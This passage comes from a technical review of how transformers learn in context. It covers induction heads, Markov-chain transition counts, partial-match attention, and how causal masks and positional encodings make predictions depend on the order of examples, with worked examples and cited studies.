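The overall counts are both symmetric and simpler than the transition counts, so this experiment can't show which property training favours. Other results suggest that it is simplicity. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies tasks in which the next token depends on several earlier ones. It constructs networks that use too few of those tokens and proves that, for very long sequences and very large weights, the loss is almost flat there, so training can stall. Most of these partial solutions depend on order. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and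 colleagues, 2024) similarly found that transformers trained on natural language learned interactions among a few tokens before those among many. In both cases, ignoring order may simply be the first stage in a progression from simpler to more complex functions.

The training data can also override the preference. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports on transformers trained only on chains in which each token depends on the previous three. When given a chain in which each token depended only on the one before it, they still used statistics based on the previous three.

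A network can learn to respect symmetries that nobody built into it, as the unconstrained classifiers of Lutz and colleagues did for input coordinates and classes. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data in which the tokens can exchange names. If the weights start in a certain small set, they stay in that set throughout training. Neither result concerns the order of examples, which the classifiers of Lutz and colleagues ignored by design.

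In studies that look at order directly, the learned preference for ignoring it has not been enough. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with a causal mask can't learn to put a shuffled list back into a standard order, which would be one way to guarantee order invariance. In *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025), a transformer that read its examples as an ordinary sequence predicted functions drawn from a Gaussian process substantially worse than one that treated the examples as a set.

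## How does pooling work on running text, where order matters?

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order when pooling them would have to continue both in the same way. Transformers still process text with the same weighted sums. In the best-understood case, one layer uses position to join each token to the token before it, and a later layer pools the resulting pairs as a set.

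### The induction head

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B came after A earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers with two attention layers, but not in those with one. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. To predict the token after A B A C A B A, they work as follows:

1. **Pairing.** In the earlier layer, each token attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into its own vector. This head uses position and ignores content.
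2. **Matching.** In the later layer, the query vector of the last token contains its own identity, A. The key vectors contain the copied predecessors, so the score is high wherever the predecessor is A.
3. **Pooling.** The value vectors contain each token's own identity, and the head adds them up with the softmax weights.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
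| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Predecessor | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Weight | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The tokens that followed A are B, C and B, so the head gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, write this output as a ratio of counts. If $N_{ab}$ is the number of times that $b$ directly follows $a$, the predicted probability of $b$ after $a$ is

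$$\frac{N_{ab}}{\sum_c N_{ac}}$$

Order matters only in the pairing step. The text A C A B A B A contains the same pairs in a different order, so the prediction stays the same. The text B B C A A A A contains the same tokens but different pairs, and the head predicts A with certainty. The causal mask doesn't interfere, because pairing uses only each token's predecessor and the last token can attend to all the others.

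*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for these heads in 34 transformers of different sizes. It proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than performance on a task with examples. This measure rose sharply early in training, just as the induction heads formed, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced it. The paper notes that its evidence for large models was only correlational.

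A later experiment weakens the proposal for tasks with examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two language models with a billion weights each on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context (31.7% of all tokens). Training therefore gave this model little reward for copying, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Yet on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the right answer as its label, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

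The experiment shows that a model can learn these tasks without the sudden rise in copying that Olsson and colleagues observed. Induction heads may still help, since the altered model had some, though fewer and weaker ones, and both models did poorly on the tasks.

### Transition counts as a sufficient summary

In a Markov chain, where each token depends only on the one before it, the pairs contain everything that the Bayes predictor needs. If $\pi(b \mid a)$ is the probability that $b$ follows $a$, the probability of a whole sequence is

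$$P(x_1) \prod_{a,b} \pi(b \mid a)^{N_{ab}}$$

If we model text as a first-order Markov chain, the probability of a sequence depends only on its first token and its transition counts, which record how often each token follows each other token. This remains true if the chain is unknown and we average over a prior on chains, just as averaging over a hidden task makes the examples in a prompt exchangeable.

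Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call a process partially exchangeable if any two sequences with the same first token and the same transition counts are equally probable. This is a much weaker symmetry than full exchangeability. The tokens of A B A C A B A have 105 different orders, and full exchangeability would require all of them to be equally probable. Partial exchangeability requires this only of orders that start with A and have the same transition counts. There are just three of these, because each transition has to begin with the token that ended the previous one.

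In their counterpart of de Finetti's theorem, Diaconis and Freedman prove that a recurrent process, meaning one that keeps returning to its first token, is partially exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. As the sequence grows, the observed transition frequencies converge to the probabilities of the hidden chain, according to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024). The theorem fails without recurrence. For example, a process that always produces three A's followed by B's forever is partially exchangeable, because no other sequence has the same first token and transition counts. But no mixture of Markov chains always produces this sequence, because a chain that can both stay at A and leave it will sometimes leave too early or too late.

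The first token matters because, given the transition counts, it determines the last token. B A C A B A B has the same transition counts as A B A C A B A, but it ends in B, so the prediction must use what followed B. If the probabilities after different tokens are independent under the prior, a model with direct access to the last token needs only the counts of what followed that token earlier in the sequence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the induction head as a circuit that computes these counts.

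The head's ratio still differs from the Bayes prediction. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first. The Bayes predictor then adds one to each count, which gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6. The head's ratio gives A a probability of 0 after only three transitions.

### Pooling over partial matches

Exact counts become even less reliable when the next token depends on several earlier ones, because most longer contexts have not appeared earlier in the text. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that softmax attention can also use contexts that match only partly.

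In their construction, the first layer has $k$ heads, which copy the previous $k$ tokens into each token. The second layer compares the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before each position $s$. In the simplest version, every place where the two agree adds $\beta$ to the score. With $m_s$ agreements, position $s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta m_s}$, and the predicted probability of token $b$ is

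$$\frac{\sum_{s:\, x_s = b} e^{\beta m_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta m_s}}$$

With $k = 2$, the current context in A B A C A B A is B A. The C in position 4 also follows B A, so it has two agreements. The B in position 6 follows C A and has one. The A's in positions 3, 5 and 7 have none. The prediction then depends on $\beta$:

| $e^\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
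| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Limit of large values | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $e^\beta = 1$ the head averages over all five positions and ignores the context. As $e^\beta \to \infty$, it counts only the one exact match. In between, it blends the two, much like Jelinek–Mercer smoothing in older language models, which mixes estimates from contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. In attention, the proportions depend on the text. If the full context has never occurred, the partial matches determine the prediction.

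A special token at the start of the text provides another kind of smoothing. In the construction, this token adds equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, whatever the context. When only one previous token matters and the head counts exact matches, a start token with the weight of three matches adds one imaginary occurrence each of A, B and C. The prediction then becomes the Bayes prediction of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In regression, a fixed token representing an imaginary example supplied the prior in the same way.

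D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five tokens, where each token depended on the previous two. Networks trained without a start token spread their attention over partial matches. Those trained with a start token instead attended to it and to exact matches. Both kinds of network came close to the Bayes predictor.

Other experiments used chains in which contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. A hand-built network with only two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained networks, and both kinds beat every method that adds a constant to the counts. A standard transformer with feed-forward layers showed the same attention patterns. This is strong evidence for the mechanism on simulated chains, but the experiments don't cover natural text.

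Both versions of the head pool symmetrically over short stretches of text instead of single tokens. Rearranging the text changes the prediction only if it changes the current context or which stretches occur.

### Renaming tokens is not reordering them

Markov chain tasks often have a second symmetry, called relabelling, which renames each token consistently throughout the text but leaves it in place. For example, A B A C A B A becomes D E D F D E D, and the right prediction changes from 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C to 2/3 for E and 1/3 for F. A network can respect this symmetry and still depend on order, as does one that always repeats the first token of the text.

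D'Angelo and colleagues prove that training can preserve the symmetry. They assume that every relabelling of a sequence is equally probable and that the initial weights favour no token, for example because all the attention matrices start at zero. Under gradient flow on unlimited data, the network then continues to treat all tokens alike.

This restricts how the second layer can compare tokens. With a vocabulary of five, a comparison between two copied tokens uses a matrix of 25 numbers, one for each ordered pair. If relabelling the tokens never changes the matrix, it has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Subtracting the off-diagonal value from every entry lowers all the scores equally, which doesn't affect the softmax. That leaves one number, the amount the score rises when the two tokens are identical. The layer can therefore test whether two tokens are identical, but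 it can't treat B as similar to C.

The symmetry doesn't determine which places in the two contexts the layer compares, or how much each match counts. It would allow a layer to compare the most recent token of the current context with the older token of an earlier one. In the experiments, however, the networks learned to compare corresponding places. On the chains with informative partial matches, they gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the older token. D'Angelo and colleagues can explain this preference by how they generated the chains, but they leave open which weights are optimal. Their theorem also assumes the copying heads are in place throughout training.

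Natural language has much less of this symmetry, because many words have fixed associations. Musat and colleagues allow for some of these associations with tasks in which a token can have a usual partner. For example, "Alan" often precedes "Turing", though in some texts it precedes "Baker". Only relabellings that keep usual partners together leave the data unchanged. Musat and colleagues also shift each block of related tokens by a random distance, so that the positional encodings show the order within a block but not how far apart the blocks are.

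In a transformer with two attention layers and one head in each, these symmetries keep the trainable weights within a 28-dimensional space if they start there. In the experiments, learning happened mostly along four of those dimensions. Three of them form an induction head by attending to the previous token, matching it to the current one and copying the result to the output. The fourth predicts a token's usual partner from memory.

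The network learned the memorised partners first, since that takes only one change to the weights, and this slowed the induction head. If a share $f_r$ of queries involve rare tokens without a usual partner, and a share $f_v$ of the rest have an unusual partner, memorisation reduces the induction head's gradient to about

$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

of its original size. With both shares at 10%, only 19% of the gradient remains. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears twice in a long context instead of once, the gradient roughly doubles.

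The proof that weights starting in these 28 dimensions stay there assumes that the embeddings and the value and output matrices are fixed. Experiments suggest that weights starting elsewhere move toward these dimensions, but there is no proof of this. The symmetry also doesn't determine which circuit forms. In a network with three layers, any two layers can form an induction head, and the random initial weights determined which two did.

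### Building input-label pairs from separate tokens

When a prompt has inputs and labels in separate tokens, an early layer can join them for the gradient-descent construction, in much the same way as an induction head joins neighbours. In the version that von Oswald and colleagues construct, the tokens alternate between inputs and labels, and each has its positional encoding in separate entries. The layer then takes two steps:

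1. The query matrix turns each token's position into the next position, so the token of $x_j$ attends to the token of $y_j$.
2. The layer adds the label to the token of $x_j$ and subtracts that token's own positional encoding.

The new token contains $x_j$ and its label $y_j$ but no information about the example's position, so later layers can pool the examples as a set.

The same operation also joins each label to the input that comes next. In the translation prompt, it would pair *loutre de mer* with *peppermint*. These extra pairs depend on the order of the examples, so the pooled sum would too. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using two heads to set them to zero. They note that such pairs could be useful in language, where any two neighbouring tokens might serve as input and label. Their construction works with linear or softmax attention, but in their experiments training succeeded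 only with softmax in the first layer.

This layer attends forward, from an input to its label, which a causal mask forbids. In a language model, the label must attend back to its input instead. Nichani and colleagues show that training can produce this arrangement. In their data, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities for the token at the later one. The parents are the same in every prompt, but the probabilities change from prompt to prompt. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous token. In a prompt of examples, each label's parent is its input, and the inputs have no parents.

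In both cases, the first layer of the trained networks attended from each token to its parent, and the second layer pooled the tokens whose parent matched the query. Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution in a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient of the first layer measures how informative the tokens in two positions are about each other, and a token's parent is the most informative about it.

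The proof assumes that the parents are in the same positions in every prompt. In ordinary text, inputs and labels vary in length, so the distance between them changes between examples. A head that attends a fixed number of tokens back would pair some labels with the wrong words. A language model therefore has to use other cues, such as the arrow in the translation prompt or a line break, to locate the start and end of each example.

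## What makes language models sensitive to the order of examples?

The best prediction from randomly chosen examples doesn't depend on their order, but language models' predictions often do. This is hard to reconcile with theories that describe these models as exact Bayesian or gradient-descent learners. The two causes are the causal mask and the positional encodings. They work in different ways, and removing only one of them doesn't eliminate the dependence on order.

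### How much accuracy changes with order

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made order sensitivity widely known in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They took four labelled sentences from SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, and tried all 24 orders on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Depending on the order, accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to about 90%, close to that of models trained on more than 60,000 reviews.

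Good orders didn't carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little on SST-2 but more on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On Subj it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across prompts that differed in both their examples and the order.

Most of the bad prompts led the model to give nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues tried correcting for this preference for one label. Accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between orders, so the preference only partly explains the sensitivity to order.

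Newer models vary less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and general knowledge, with ten sets of examples in ten random orders each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average when only the order changed, and 2.3 points when the examples changed but the order followed a fixed rule. A standard deviation of 2 points puts the best and worst of ten orders roughly 6 points apart. These are the standard deviations for some of the models, in percentage points:

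| Model | Reordering the examples | Changing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Larger models tend to be less sensitive to order, but the Llama model in the table varied more than its 1-billion-parameter version. The measure counts any randomness in a model's answers as sensitivity to order, so it may overstate the sensitivity of models that sample their answers.

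Accuracy also understates the effect because a model can score the same with two orders while getting different questions right. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) had a model sort sentences into two classes with made-up labels such as *foo* and *bar*, and measured the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong labels on each prompt. Reordering twelve examples left the average difference unchanged but shifted the difference by more than 1 on half of the prompts. A shift of 1 changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 2.7, enough to reverse a close decision.

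### Does the effect fade in long prompts?

Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always make their order matter less, even though each example then contributes a smaller share of the evidence. With GPT-2, Lu and colleagues found that the variation between orders stayed high as they added examples and sometimes grew. Later work on models with long contexts found that it shrank for classification. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced that result in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, then tested reasoning tasks, in which every example includes a worked solution. On those tasks, they report that variation between orders grows as the prompt gets longer.

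They repeated the reasoning tests on a fresh sample of examples, with five random orders for each prompt length. These are the standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128 examples) |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
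| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |

The variation rose in three of the four models, but most of the numbers are small. The number theory test has 540 questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each one correctly, its accuracy would vary by 1.3 points between runs of the same prompt. The real figure is lower, because a model gets some questions right every time, but random sampling could still account for much of the variation in the Qwen3 rows. Only the Llama numbers are clearly too large to be explained this way.

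A more direct test compared two orders of the same examples. In one, the content of successive worked solutions changed gradually, as measured by a separate model's embeddings. In the other, neighbouring solutions were still related, but the direction of change kept shifting sharply. With 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%. On number theory, the gap was 2.4 points with 16 examples and 3.2 with 128. Order can therefore matter a good deal even for a strong reasoning model, but these results don't show that it always matters more in longer prompts.

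### How the causal mask brings order in

The causal mask makes the query depend on order only from the second layer on, as the averaging example in the first section showed. By then, the vectors for early examples contain information from less of the prompt than the vectors for late ones, and the query pools them all.

Ding and colleagues worked out the consequences for the linear attention layers that carry out gradient descent. With full attention, all tokens share one vector of regression weights, $w$. With the mask, each position $j$ has its own:

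$$w_j^{(l)} = w_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\left(y_i - w_i^{(l-1)\top} x_i\right) x_i$$

The sum stops at $j$, and each example's residual comes from that example's own weights, $w_i$. The query's prediction uses $w_n$, the weights of the last position.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) in that order, with a learning rate of 0.1, so that $\eta/n$ is 0.05.

1. In the first layer, (1, 2) attends only to itself and gets $w_1 = 0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. The second example and the query attend to both examples and get 0.05 × (2 + 6) = 0.4, as with full attention.
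2. The residual of (1, 2) is now 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. With full attention it would be 1.6. The residual of (2, 3) is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 in both cases.
3. In the second layer, the query's weight becomes 0.4 + 0.05 × (1.9 × 1 + 2.2 × 2) = 0.715. With full attention it would be 0.7.

If (2, 3) comes first, its own weight after one layer is 0.3 and its residual is 2.4. The other example now has the residual 1.6, so the second layer gives the query 0.4 + 0.05 × (2.4 × 2 + 1.6 × 1) = 0.72. The difference between the two orders grows with depth:

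| Layers | Full attention, either order | Mask, (1, 2) first | Mask, (2, 3) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.715 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| Limit | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the limit, full attention reaches the least-squares solution, 1.6. The masked layers stop changing only when every example's residual under its own weights is zero, so the last position must fit the last example exactly. With a single input dimension, that example alone determines the weight, which is 3/2 when (2, 3) comes last and 2 when (1, 2) does. For the query 3, the predictions are 4.5 and 6, respectively.

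For any number of dimensions, Ding and colleagues prove that the limits at successive positions follow

$$w_{j+1}^* = w_j^* + \frac{y_{j+1} - w_j^{*\top} x_{j+1}}{\|x_{j+1}\|^2}\, x_{j+1}$$

This is online gradient descent, which takes one step for each example in turn. Here each step is just long enough to fit the new example and can worsen the fit to earlier ones. Online gradient descent normally needs steps that shrink over time to settle on the best solution. These steps don't shrink, so Ding and colleagues conclude that the masked network may miss the least-squares solution however many layers and examples it has.

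How much this matters depends on the noise in the labels. If the labels are noisy, each step fits the noise in the newest label along with the signal, so the weights never settle. With exact labels, the error falls to zero, but slowly. In 16 dimensions, with inputs that favour no direction, each new example removes on average one sixteenth of the remaining squared error. About 8% is left after 40 examples, whereas least squares reaches zero after 16.

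Experiments support this. With 40 noiseless examples in 16 dimensions, the masked network's squared error on new queries stayed above 0.1 no matter how many layers it had, while the error with full attention kept falling as layers were added. With unlimited layers, the masked network needed more than 100 examples to bring its error below 0.01. It needed even more when the inputs were off-centre and so pointed in similar directions.

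### Trained networks with and without the mask

The construction uses linear attention and fixed weights. Ding and colleagues tested whether ordinary transformers have the same disadvantage by training 24-layer softmax networks on three synthetic tasks, with 40 examples per prompt. They also trained networks on sequences with repeatedly reshuffled examples, so that a masked network would see the same data in many orders.

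| Task | Full attention | Causal mask | Causal mask, reshuffled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Nonlinear regression, squared error | 0.00009 | 0.0029 | 0.0018 |
| Three-way classification, errors | 27.6% | 32.1% | 26.2% |

On classification, reshuffling closed the gap between masked and full attention; full attention with the same reshuffled data had an error rate of 26.1%. On regression, a large gap remained. How much the mask increases error therefore depends on the task and the training data, and a network can learn to avoid some of that increase.

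Ding and colleagues pretrained pairs of T5 language models that were identical except for the mask, then fine-tuned them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the largest pair scored 39.5% with full attention over the prompt and 30.5% with the causal mask. When they fine-tuned PaLM 2 both ways, its largest version scored 81.4% with full attention and 78.0% with the causal mask. PaLM 2 had already been pretrained with a mixture of objectives, and they don't claim that full attention would help a model pretrained only with a causal mask, as GPT-3 was.

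These scores don't isolate the effect of order among the examples, because full attention also lets words attend to later words in the same example, which may help the model read. A captioning experiment with PaLI-X, a model for images and text, separates the effects of attention within and between examples. With four examples and a strict causal mask, its captions scored 102.3 on a measure of agreement with human captions. Allowing full attention within each example, but not to later examples, raised the score to 104.8, and full attention throughout raised it to 106.7. With eight examples, the scores were 104.9, 106.0 and 107.5. Roughly half of the improvement came from full attention within examples, and the rest from letting early examples attend to later ones.

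### Positional encodings and recency

Fang and colleagues call the causal mask the root of order sensitivity, and they redesign it to make predictions independent of order. They also mention positional encodings as a source. Encodings act more directly than the mask because they can change the query's attention to an example based on its position, even in the first layer.

Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism*, describe such an encoding as a prior over positions. Suppose it adds to each score $s_i$ a term $g_i$ that depends only on the distance between example and query. The softmax then gives

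$$a_i \propto e^{s_i}\, e^{g_i}$$

so each weight is a product of a factor for content and a factor for position. One encoding of this kind, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token of distance. If the amount is 0.01 and each example is 20 tokens long, every example counts about 82% as much as the one after it. With twelve equally relevant examples, the first gets 11% of the weight of the last. This is recency bias, the tendency of late examples to count more than early ones.

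Many current models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. The effect of distance then also depends on the content of the tokens, so the weight doesn't split into a content factor and a position factor. Because there is no single curve of position weights, researchers have to measure recency in the trained model.

Gao and Gao found that about ninety attention heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B attend to examples of the same class as the query and copy their labels. These heads' scores are 0.5 to 0.85 higher for the last example than for the first, so when both match the query equally well, the last gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight. About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to predict the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled those heads, the model favoured the last label in the prompt.

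So training corrects for recency on average, which is why reordering leaves the mean unchanged, but the correction doesn't cancel the effect in each prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the copying heads weight late examples more heavily because of the positional encodings or the mask.

Models that take images also show a recency effect. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, reports it on 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the query. Placing such an example last is a natural way to test for the effect, but a model that repeats the last answer would also do well.

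No position effect seems to hold for all models. Lu and colleagues compared the six ways of arranging two positive and two negative labels, and found that the ranking of these patterns in one model poorly predicted the ranking in another. If every model simply favoured the last label, the rankings should agree more closely.

### Why removing the encodings isn't enough

The gradient-descent layers in the worked example have no positional encodings, yet under the causal mask they give 1.5 for one order and 2 for the other. Bianchessi and colleagues describe a causal mask without encodings as a uniform prior over the tokens up to the current one, but this prior stops being neutral once layers are stacked.

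In the two-layer averaging network from the first section, the first example's value goes into the vectors of all three examples, so its share of the final average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. The second example gets 28% and the third 11%.

The mask favours the first example here, but it favours the last in the gradient-descent network with many layers. The mask allows order to affect the output, while what the layers compute determines which positions it favours. A recency effect from the encodings can add to this effect or offset it. This may partly explain why good orders transfer so poorly between models.

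### Could a model sort its examples first?

A model could in principle avoid this sensitivity by sorting the examples, say alphabetically, before using them. Every shuffled version of a prompt would then produce the same list. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* studies an easier version of this task, in which the input includes the permutation used to shuffle the list, so the model only has to undo it.

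The main theorem concerns transformers with a causal mask and only attention layers. For any number of layers, any weights and any shuffle that changes the order, there is some list whose original order the network can't restore anywhere in its residual stream. Restoring the order means moving at least one item to an earlier position, and the mask prevents information from moving that way. If the shuffled list is *b, a*, the first position would have to hold *a*, but it can't attend to the second position, where *a* is. Feed-forward layers wouldn't help, because they act on each token separately.

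According to the paper, two attention layers are enough if the mask is removed or if blank tokens follow the list. The blank tokens come after all the items and can attend to all of them, so the network can write the restored list there. In an experiment with lists of ten items, a trained network with the mask had a squared error of about 2.5, the same as guessing, while one without the mask reached 0.00015.

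The theorem rules out one way to achieve order invariance, but it doesn't prove that masked models must be sensitive to order. Sorting is sufficient for invariance but not necessary. A transformer with a causal mask can compute a symmetric function of its examples without sorting them, for instance by pooling them once at the query and leaving the rest of the computation to the feed-forward part.

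The many tokens that a reasoning model writes between the prompt and its answer are a practical counterpart to the blank tokens, since all of them can attend to every example. The paper conjectures that they help partly by providing extra room. If so, reasoning models have room to put their examples in order, but the results for GPT-5.2 suggest that they don't reliably use it to cancel the effect of order.

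## Do language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent or Bayesian inference?

The two best-known descriptions of how language models learn in context are gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Reordering the examples in a prompt often changes what a language model predicts, but it doesn't change the result of gradient descent on all the examples at once, or of Bayesian inference that treats the examples as exchangeable. Whether order sensitivity refutes these descriptions depends on how closely they have to fit the model's behavior, and on which version of gradient descent or which prior they assume.

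### Prompting as hidden fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a pretrained language model in effect fine-tunes itself on its prompt. They start from a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training example adds to the layer's matrix the product of an error signal $e_i$ and the example's input $x_i$, so the output for a new input $q$ is

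$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) q = W_0 q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top q)$$

The last sum is linear attention with the error signals as value vectors. Dai and colleagues then apply the same equation in reverse. They drop the softmax from a language model's attention and separate the part that comes from the examples:

$$\Big(W_{\text{zero}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

Here $W_{\text{zero}}$ gives the output without any examples. They interpret the sum as a weight update and the value vectors $v_i$ as "meta-gradients".

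In the equation for training, however, $e_i$ comes from the gradient of a loss, while $v_i$ is whatever the value matrix produces. Von Oswald and colleagues had to choose particular matrices to turn the values into residuals. Without such a restriction, every linear attention layer can be rewritten this way, including one with random weights, so evidence that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent has to come from experiments.

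Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on six classification tasks, using up to 32 examples and two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. Prompting corrected 86% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. The two methods moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The cosine similarity between their changes averaged 0.19 and 0.23 in the two models, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored about 0.

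The overlap in corrected questions is weak evidence. On the film reviews of SST-2, the smaller model's overlap was 92%, but it answered 93% of all questions correctly with a prompt, so a high overlap was likely anyway. On the harder SST-5, the overlap of 67% exceeded the accuracy of 45%, but that may be because both methods do well on the easier questions.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports a problem with the cosine similarities too. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. If two unrelated random changes are each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as the original vector, this scaling leaves part of that vector in both differences, giving them a similarity of 0.25.

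Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, measured changes in attention scores the same way, and repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which can't learn in context:

| Task | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Scores, trained | Scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
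| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five tasks. The results for attention scores were more mixed, and the trained model had a large advantage on SST-5. Most of the similarity seems to come from the architecture or the measure rather than from anything the model learned.

They also point out that in fine-tuning, the gradient for an early layer depends on all the layers after it, whereas in a forward pass each layer has access only to earlier ones. They therefore tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, though both are still low.

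### From what a transformer can do to what language models do

The construction of von Oswald and colleagues supports the weaker claim that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this is little evidence that language models do so. One reason is that a language model, unlike the transformers in the regression experiments, trains on ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges without being a training objective.

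Shen and colleagues also compare the constructed weights with real ones. If inputs and labels each had 4,096 entries, the embedding size of the language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros, even if very small weights are counted as zeros. But this comparison depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates of every token, and the weights with them, fills in the zeros without changing what a linear attention layer computes. The number of independent directions that a matrix uses would be a better test, since rotation doesn't affect it.

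A third objection is that the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, while its ability to learn in context stayed about the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that a demonstration for one setting of the weights isn't enough. But many settings can carry out the same algorithm, so these changes don't rule out gradient descent either.

### The argument from order

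Shen and colleagues' most direct argument uses order sensitivity. A learning algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, in this argument, if training the model on the examples in any order and then giving it the query alone always produces the same prediction as the full prompt in that order. Reordering the examples must therefore affect both predictions in the same way. In-context learning can't be equivalent to gradient descent on the whole batch, because reordering changes a language model's in-context predictions but has no effect on that kind of gradient descent. The same reasoning applies if gradient descent changes only a small model within the larger one.

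The proof takes one line because the definition requires exact equality, which no one expects of a trained network, so an approximate version is more useful. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.6 with them in another. An algorithm that ignores order gives the same probability for both, so it must differ from the model by at least 0.15 on one of them. A model with large order effects therefore can't closely approximate any such algorithm, though a model with small ones might.

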